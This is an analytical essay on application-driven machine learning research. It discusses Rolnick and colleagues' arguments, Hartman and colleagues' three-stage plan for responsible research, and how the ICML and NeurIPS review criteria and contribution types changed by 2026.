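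Another test built on realistic tasks ranks models differently from Epoch's. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis built it with help from 14 specialist data suppliers, and its 206 tasks cover 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, while calling the model bad at software engineering. Both tests aim to measure real work, but different models come first. This supports Rolnick and colleagues' point that the right measure depends on the use. It also means that realistic tasks alone don't make a test a reliable guide to other people's work.

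Sutton's supporters can point to how much general models now do. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI #196*. In biology, 35 of 322 laboratory-made proteins that GPT-6.2 had helped design attached to their targets, according to Linford (2026) in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results for freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges rated the best AI system's work at least as good as a paid professional's on 2.5% of projects when the test began, and on 15.8% with Claude Fable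 5.

This breadth weakens the case for building a new algorithm for every problem. Ten years ago each of these jobs would have needed its own program, if anyone could have written one. It is harder to say how much the case is weakened, because none of these results compares a general model with the best specialised one. A protein designer can't tell from 35 successes in 322 which kind to use. In the freelance test, more than four-fifths of the projects also went unfinished.

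Other parts of the argument for ADML remain untested. In each of these cases, people chose the problem and decided what counted as success. They tested the proteins by making them in a laboratory and seeing whether they attached. Epoch's staff had to write down what they expect of a good chart or research plan before they could grade one. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes the newest model as close to matching human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but he finds its remaining gaps harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. If so, finding them will take more of the specialised knowledge that application-driven researchers bring, even if the algorithm is entirely general.

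### Who chooses the problem and judges the result

Rolnick and colleagues admit to largely leaving out how researchers choose applications and who decides what counts as a solution. They acknowledge that some applications that drive innovation harm society, and that even the way researchers build a solution can have bad effects, and they refer readers to other work on these questions. The omission matters because real-world applications are not always beneficial. A system that helps an employer watch its workers could start from a real need, use the right measures and meet every other condition for good application-driven research.

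Hartman and colleagues accept the case for application-driven research but argue that it will bring meaningful benefits only if researchers also take responsibility for its effects. They complain that much existing writing on "responsible AI" never specifies who is responsible, for what and to whom. They also reject technological determinism, the idea that technology changes society by its own momentum, because it treats the people affected as onlookers. They warn that careless use of machine learning in farming could worsen child labour or help to push smallholders and indigenous people off their land, harms that are possible even when a model predicts harvests accurately.

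Their remedy has three stages. In the first, before any modelling, researchers form a team from several disciplines that includes people whose knowledge comes from outside universities. They then plan the study with the people it concerns, either by repeatedly adjusting a design to fit what users want or by building a long-term relationship with a community.

The second stage covers design. The team works to make the model's reasoning easier to follow and identifies the laws and professional duties that already apply in the field, such as those of doctors or engineers. It questions its assumptions, including that AI is the right tool, and asks what it has left unmeasured. It also picks measures of success that suit the setting, to use alongside standard benchmarks.

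In the third stage, the team tests the system in a series of digital trial environments. It looks for hazards and checks whether the earlier assumptions still hold as the system grows and its data change. Senior researchers also train successors and build a community that can carry on the work. Hartman and colleagues compare this stage with the regulation of medicines and food, where regulators require testing before and after a product goes on sale.

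Parts of this plan were already in the 2024 paper, which recommends close relationships with policymakers and local communities and measures that fit the application. Hartman and colleagues add attention to law, the option of not using AI, and continued testing. They offer the plan as a starting point and support it with examples and earlier scholarship. But they do not compare projects that followed the three stages with projects that did not, so it is unknown how much the stages improve results or how much time they add.

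They also reject turning the plan into a checklist, because a checklist would strip away the context that makes each case different. The objection is fair, but it leaves a reviewer or funder without a clear way to tell a serious effort from a token one. They also argue that publishing a model's code is not enough, because that kind of openness does little about the concentration of the AI industry in a few companies.

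Their answer on who chooses the applications is incomplete. Consulting a community early lets it change or object to a project, but the plan has no rule for when the community is divided or disagrees with the funder. In practice, funders have a lot of influence. Organisations that wanted better results on their own problems paid for the four competitions that Fang and colleagues used. SemiAnalysis chose fields for its test where it expects the most advanced models to matter most, so it included quantitative trading and left out government. Hartman and colleagues think the most important work addresses the needs of marginalised and underserved communities, which can rarely pay for a competition or benchmark.

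## Proposals for reviewing, hiring and teaching, and what conferences have changed

Rolnick and colleagues think that reviewers at the main conferences reject too much good applied work, and they list four common complaints from reviewers. Each complaint is sometimes right, but Rolnick and colleagues object when reviewers make it without considering whether it fits the paper.

### Four complaints

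Reviewers who don't recognise a paper's datasets often ask for results on ones they know, such as ImageNet. This request makes little sense for a satellite-mapping method, because a design that suits satellite images is generally a poor fit for ImageNet, and vice versa. Researchers may also avoid a standard dataset because of toxic content, known errors or the way its makers produced it. Rolnick co-wrote a study of how ImageNet misrepresents biodiversity. Reviewers' objections to an unfamiliar dataset are fair when it is badly documented, when the paper doesn't compare its method with suitable existing methods, or when the paper claims that its method works for images in general.

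Rolnick and his coauthors concede most on the second complaint, limited applicability. They accept that papers using existing techniques on a narrow problem mostly belong in other journals, but they object when reviewers treat all of agriculture, ecology or healthcare as a niche. They also say reviewers expect too many benchmarks from applied papers, since each benchmark may take considerable work to prepare and an important topic may have only a few good datasets.

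The other two complaints, "too simple" and "not innovative", can arise because a method works well. A reviewer who sees a simple method beat complicated ones may doubt the result, or may assume that "someone must have done it before". Rolnick and colleagues report that the second response is surprisingly common. They reply that simplicity may be the goal, since users need something they can run at scale, and that working out how to combine known components can require a deep understanding of the task.

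Still, a reviewer has good reason to be suspicious if the competing methods were poorly prepared, since preparation alone made a large difference in satellite mapping. A reviewer who can name the earlier work can also fairly call a paper "not innovative". In its main track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers who question a paper's novelty to provide references.

### The usual criteria, applied to applied work

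Conferences commonly ask reviewers about originality, quality, clarity and significance. Rolnick and colleagues keep all four and explain what each should mean for an applied paper. Originality can come from a new method, a new combination of old ones or a new task. A new task may be a new way of framing or evaluating existing data. On quality, they would accept unfamiliar datasets that are well documented and tested. They want comparisons with classical methods as well as the state of the art, and often ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time to see how much it matters.

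They are more critical of applied researchers when they discuss clarity. They write that applied papers often fail because they are written for the wrong audience. A paper for a machine learning conference should explain the applied field, define its jargon and describe the method in more detail than an applied journal might expect. They call significance the hardest criterion to agree on. They argue that the work must have some importance for machine learning, but that its importance for another field can also count.

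Reviewers who accept that rule could still disagree about how much importance is enough, so the choice of reviewers matters. The authors want each applied paper to have some reviewers, though not necessarily all, with experience in the relevant field. These reviewers can tell whether the problem is real and whether the paper solves it or only claims to address it. Conferences would have to invite more of them and get better at matching them to papers. Keyword matching struggles with words like "forests", which may mean trees or the random forest algorithm.

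Rolnick and his co-authors say barriers are already lower where applied researchers have formed a community of authors and reviewers, as in materials science at NeurIPS and ICML and in ecology at the computer vision conferences. That fits their view that knowledgeable reviewers make a difference, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that larger communities have learned to write the kind of paper these conferences accept.

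### Hiring and teaching

Rolnick and his coauthors argue that employers should expect fewer papers from applied candidates, because framing a problem and collecting data take time, especially when the work needs a community's permission. Some of those papers will be in unfamiliar venues, as the first papers on U-Net and physics-informed neural networks were. To check a candidate's claims of practical impact, a committee can consult researchers in the field or ask for a reference letter from an expert outside computer science. The letter may be the most useful suggestion, since expecting fewer papers does not help a committee judge whether a candidate published slowly because the work was careful. After hiring, they say, institutions should provide data engineers to prepare real-world data, support for collaboration between disciplines and help with turning research into products. They also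 observe that many senior applied researchers moved from methods research to applied work only after they had jobs and recognition. They give no numbers, but if they are right, committees have had little practice at judging people who did applied work from the start.

Rolnick and colleagues argue that teaching passes on the same preferences. Courses present algorithms in isolation, each more accurate than the last. Kaggle competitions, which are public prediction contests, give students a leaderboard and data that someone else has already done the hard work of preparing. Rolnick and colleagues want introductory classes to cover both methods-driven and application-driven research, and ideally they want degrees to require some exposure to an area such as health or climate. They also want students to work through a full project and take courses in other fields, and they want careers advice to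 mention public-sector jobs in areas such as weather and transport. They argue that a narrow focus on methods drives away students from underrepresented groups, and they describe applied communities as often much more diverse, but they cite no figures for either claim. They also don't discuss what an already crowded degree should drop to make room for these additions.

### New wording at ICML

ICML had an area for applied work before the paper appeared. Its 2023 call for papers listed "Applications" as a topic, with examples such as healthcare and climate science. In the 2024 call, ICML kept the name and added that it welcomed strong papers without new methods or theory. For 2025, ICML renamed the area "Application-Driven Machine Learning" and defined it as innovative techniques, problems and datasets that interest machine learning researchers and respond to the needs of end users. It kept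 the name and definition for 2026.

The new definition is closer to the one in the 2024 paper, but in one respect it is stricter than the old wording. In 2024, a strong application of an existing method to an existing problem clearly qualified. A submission now needs something innovative, though a new problem or dataset is enough. Rolnick and colleagues make much the same distinction between papers for ICML and papers for a journal in the field of application.

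The instructions to reviewers changed less. In 2024 and 2025, ICML told reviewers that originality may come from "application to a new domain". For 2026, it changed this phrase to "application to a real-world use case". Applied work could already count as original, but the new wording shifts attention from being first in a field to serving an actual use. The guidance on significance changed more. In 2024, ICML asked reviewers whether the results were valuable to the broader ICML community. In 2026, it asked whether even "modest or domain-specific" improvements could open new directions or be of practical use.

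ICML's reviewers were therefore working under instructions to define originality broadly when Rolnick and colleagues posted their complaint. This is consistent with their claim that the problem is how reviewers interpret the rules, but it is also a reason to doubt that better wording will fix it.

### Use-Inspired papers at NeurIPS

NeurIPS (2026) went further, announcing on its blog that main-track authors now choose one of five contribution types: General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility, or Negative Results. A Use-Inspired paper mainly contributes a way of framing or designing approaches for a specific real-world application. Reviewers use the same form for every type, scoring each of four criteria from 1 to 4, but interpret the criteria according to the type. They must select the paper's type on the form to confirm they have read the guidance for it. The handbook also asks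 area chairs to consider whether reviewers are adapting fairly to the paper's type.

NeurIPS addresses all four complaints that Rolnick and colleagues list in its reviewing guidelines. Reviewers should expect non-standard datasets and encourage them where the use case justifies them. Impact on an important use case can count as significance, and new ideas that are simple to apply "may be especially valuable". A new combination of existing methods, or a new framing of a familiar problem, can count as original.

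The two texts agree most closely on clarity. Both ask authors to write for machine learning readers and explain any jargon. On originality, a paper may apply existing methods in a new context, but NeurIPS adds that it should analyse why particular choices work or fail, so that people developing methods can learn from it.

NeurIPS is stricter about one part of quality. The use case must come from needs that people outside the conference already have, and authors should not invent one to justify an interesting methods problem. The task, method and measures of success must also fit that use. Rolnick and colleagues wanted reviewers with experience in the field to make this judgement, but the Use-Inspired guidance does not call for such reviewers. It also omits Rolnick and colleagues' advice on ablations. Hartman and colleagues warn that a real need can still be harmful, and NeurIPS handles that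 possibility through a separate ethics review.

Both texts count value to machine learning and to the field of application as significance. Rolnick and colleagues require some value to machine learning, whereas NeurIPS writes only that significance "can encompass" both. The NeurIPS overall score uses the same scale for every type of paper, and that scale does not mention value to other fields. A 5, meaning "accept", requires high potential value to at least one sub-area of AI or a moderate-to-high impact on several areas. A reviewer could therefore give a forestry paper top marks for significance and still hesitate to recommend it, unless machine learning for forestry counts as a sub-area of AI.

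The resemblance between the two texts is probably not a coincidence. Feedbagel's *All Topics*, which carries copies of NeurIPS blog posts, lists Rolnick as one of five program chairs, who are in charge of the conference's papers. The senior program chair, Finale Doshi-Velez, put the team together (NeurIPS, 2026). Rolnick's co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi had been a program chair the year before, according to NeurIPS's *Organizing Committee*. The guidelines don't cite the 2024 paper or name whoever drafted them, but it is reasonable to credit the paper with some influence because its lead author was a program chair. The evidence that the paper influenced ICML is much weaker. ICML's 2025 call uses the paper's term without citing the paper, and a shared term doesn't establish where the idea came from.

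### One paper, judged twice

NeurIPS lists "Estimating Canopy Height at Scale" (2024), by Pauls and colleagues, as an example of Use-Inspired work. The paper uses machine learning to estimate the height of forest canopies. NeurIPS describes its core models as not new. Pauls and colleagues analyse what makes the problem and its data special, and introduce a new loss function to account for it. A loss function is the formula that scores a model's errors during training, so changing it changes which errors training does most to reduce.

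The table applies the two sets of standards to that description.

| Criterion | Methods-driven habits | Use-Inspired guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | Weak: the models already exist and only the loss function is new | Good: the new loss function follows from an analysis of the data, which others can learn from |
| Quality | In doubt until the authors report results on standard image benchmarks | Depends on whether people need canopy heights, whether the data and measures suit that need, and how the method compares with those already in use |
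| Clarity | Background on forests takes space from the algorithm | Good if a reader who knows nothing about forestry can follow it |
| Significance | Low: one task in one field | Potentially high: better forest data count, and so does any wider use of the loss function |

Originality changes most, although the facts about the paper are the same in both columns. For quality, the guidance changes the questions reviewers ask but doesn't guarantee a higher score. A reviewer who knew Ploton and colleagues' work on biomass would also ask whether the test forests were far enough from the training forests. NeurIPS doesn't specifically ask reviewers to check this, which is one reason to have someone on the panel who knows the field.

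Not every reviewer writes the kind of bad review described in the middle column. ICML published this paper in 2024, under the older instructions. NeurIPS's other Use-Inspired example, a paper on a method for imitating a global climate model, illustrates a similar point about benchmarks. The paper reports extensive experiments on a single dataset, which NeurIPS calls well chosen, and compares the method with models from both machine learning and physics.

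### Acceptance rates

Rolnick and colleagues give no rejection rates, and the conferences' overall figures do not show how often applied papers get bad reviews. ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2025) reports 3,260 papers in the main track and an acceptance rate of 27%. The following year, ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 of 24,661 submissions, or 26.6%. Neither fact sheet divides the papers by area. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that 5,290 of 21,575 submissions were accepted, or 24.5%, but NeurIPS did not have contribution types until the following year.

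Outsiders can't easily work out the missing rates, because they can count the applied papers that were accepted but not the ones that were rejected. Paper Copilot's *ICML statistics* lists 12,107 submissions to ICML 2025 but only 162 visible rejections, since authors decide whether to make their rejected papers public.

Even complete figures would need careful reading. Suppose that authors submit 1,000 applied papers, of which 300 really belong in a medical or forestry journal, and reviewers rightly reject those. If they accept the other 700 at the ordinary rate of 27%, then

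acceptance rate for applied papers = (0.27 × 700) ÷ 1,000 = 18.9%

That is eight points below the average, without any unfairness. Bias could also exist without showing up in the totals. Rolnick and colleagues believe that students learn to expect rejection for applied work. If researchers respond by submitting only their strongest applied papers, biased reviewers could still accept 27% of them.

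Contribution types make the comparison even harder because authors choose which type to submit under. Some may add a superficial use case to a weak methods paper, and others may submit a strong applied paper under General. A difference in acceptance rates between the two types would reflect these choices as well as reviewers' behaviour.

The diagnosis therefore still depends on the experience of people who do applied work. NeurIPS's handbook tells area chairs that unfashionable subjects "should be treated fairly but often aren't", which lends some support because organisers see far more reviews than any single author. But the remark is about unfashionable work of every kind, and with Rolnick among the program chairs it is not independent confirmation.

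### Shelter or separation

Rolnick and colleagues credit the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks, and the social impact track at AAAI, another large AI conference, with giving applied papers a venue. But they also call some of these tracks workarounds that they hope will become obsolete. They worry more about workshops and specialist conferences, because useful ideas can stay there without reaching the rest of the field.

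The Use-Inspired type separates applied work less than a separate track does, since the papers stay in the main track and share its review form. However, an applied paper whose main contribution is a dataset or an evaluation still goes to a different track with a different form, even though Rolnick and colleagues count new tasks and tests among applied research's main contributions.

The Use-Inspired label has its own risks. If applications put reviewers off, as Kerner complained, reviewers who see the label may be put off before they start reading. NeurIPS states that the bar is high for Concept & Feasibility and Negative Results papers but does not say this about Use-Inspired ones, so some reviewers may think Use-Inspired is the easy category. The choice is final, so authors cannot move a paper to General if reviewers decide that its use case is artificial. Applied papers submitted as General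 could suffer too if reviewers come to expect all applied work to carry the label, although the General guidelines also accept new tasks, framings and measures as original.

The label seems worth having on balance. It reveals little to reviewers, who can usually tell from the title that a paper is about forests or hospitals, but it gives authors and area chairs a written standard to cite when a reviewer of a forest map asks for results on ImageNet.
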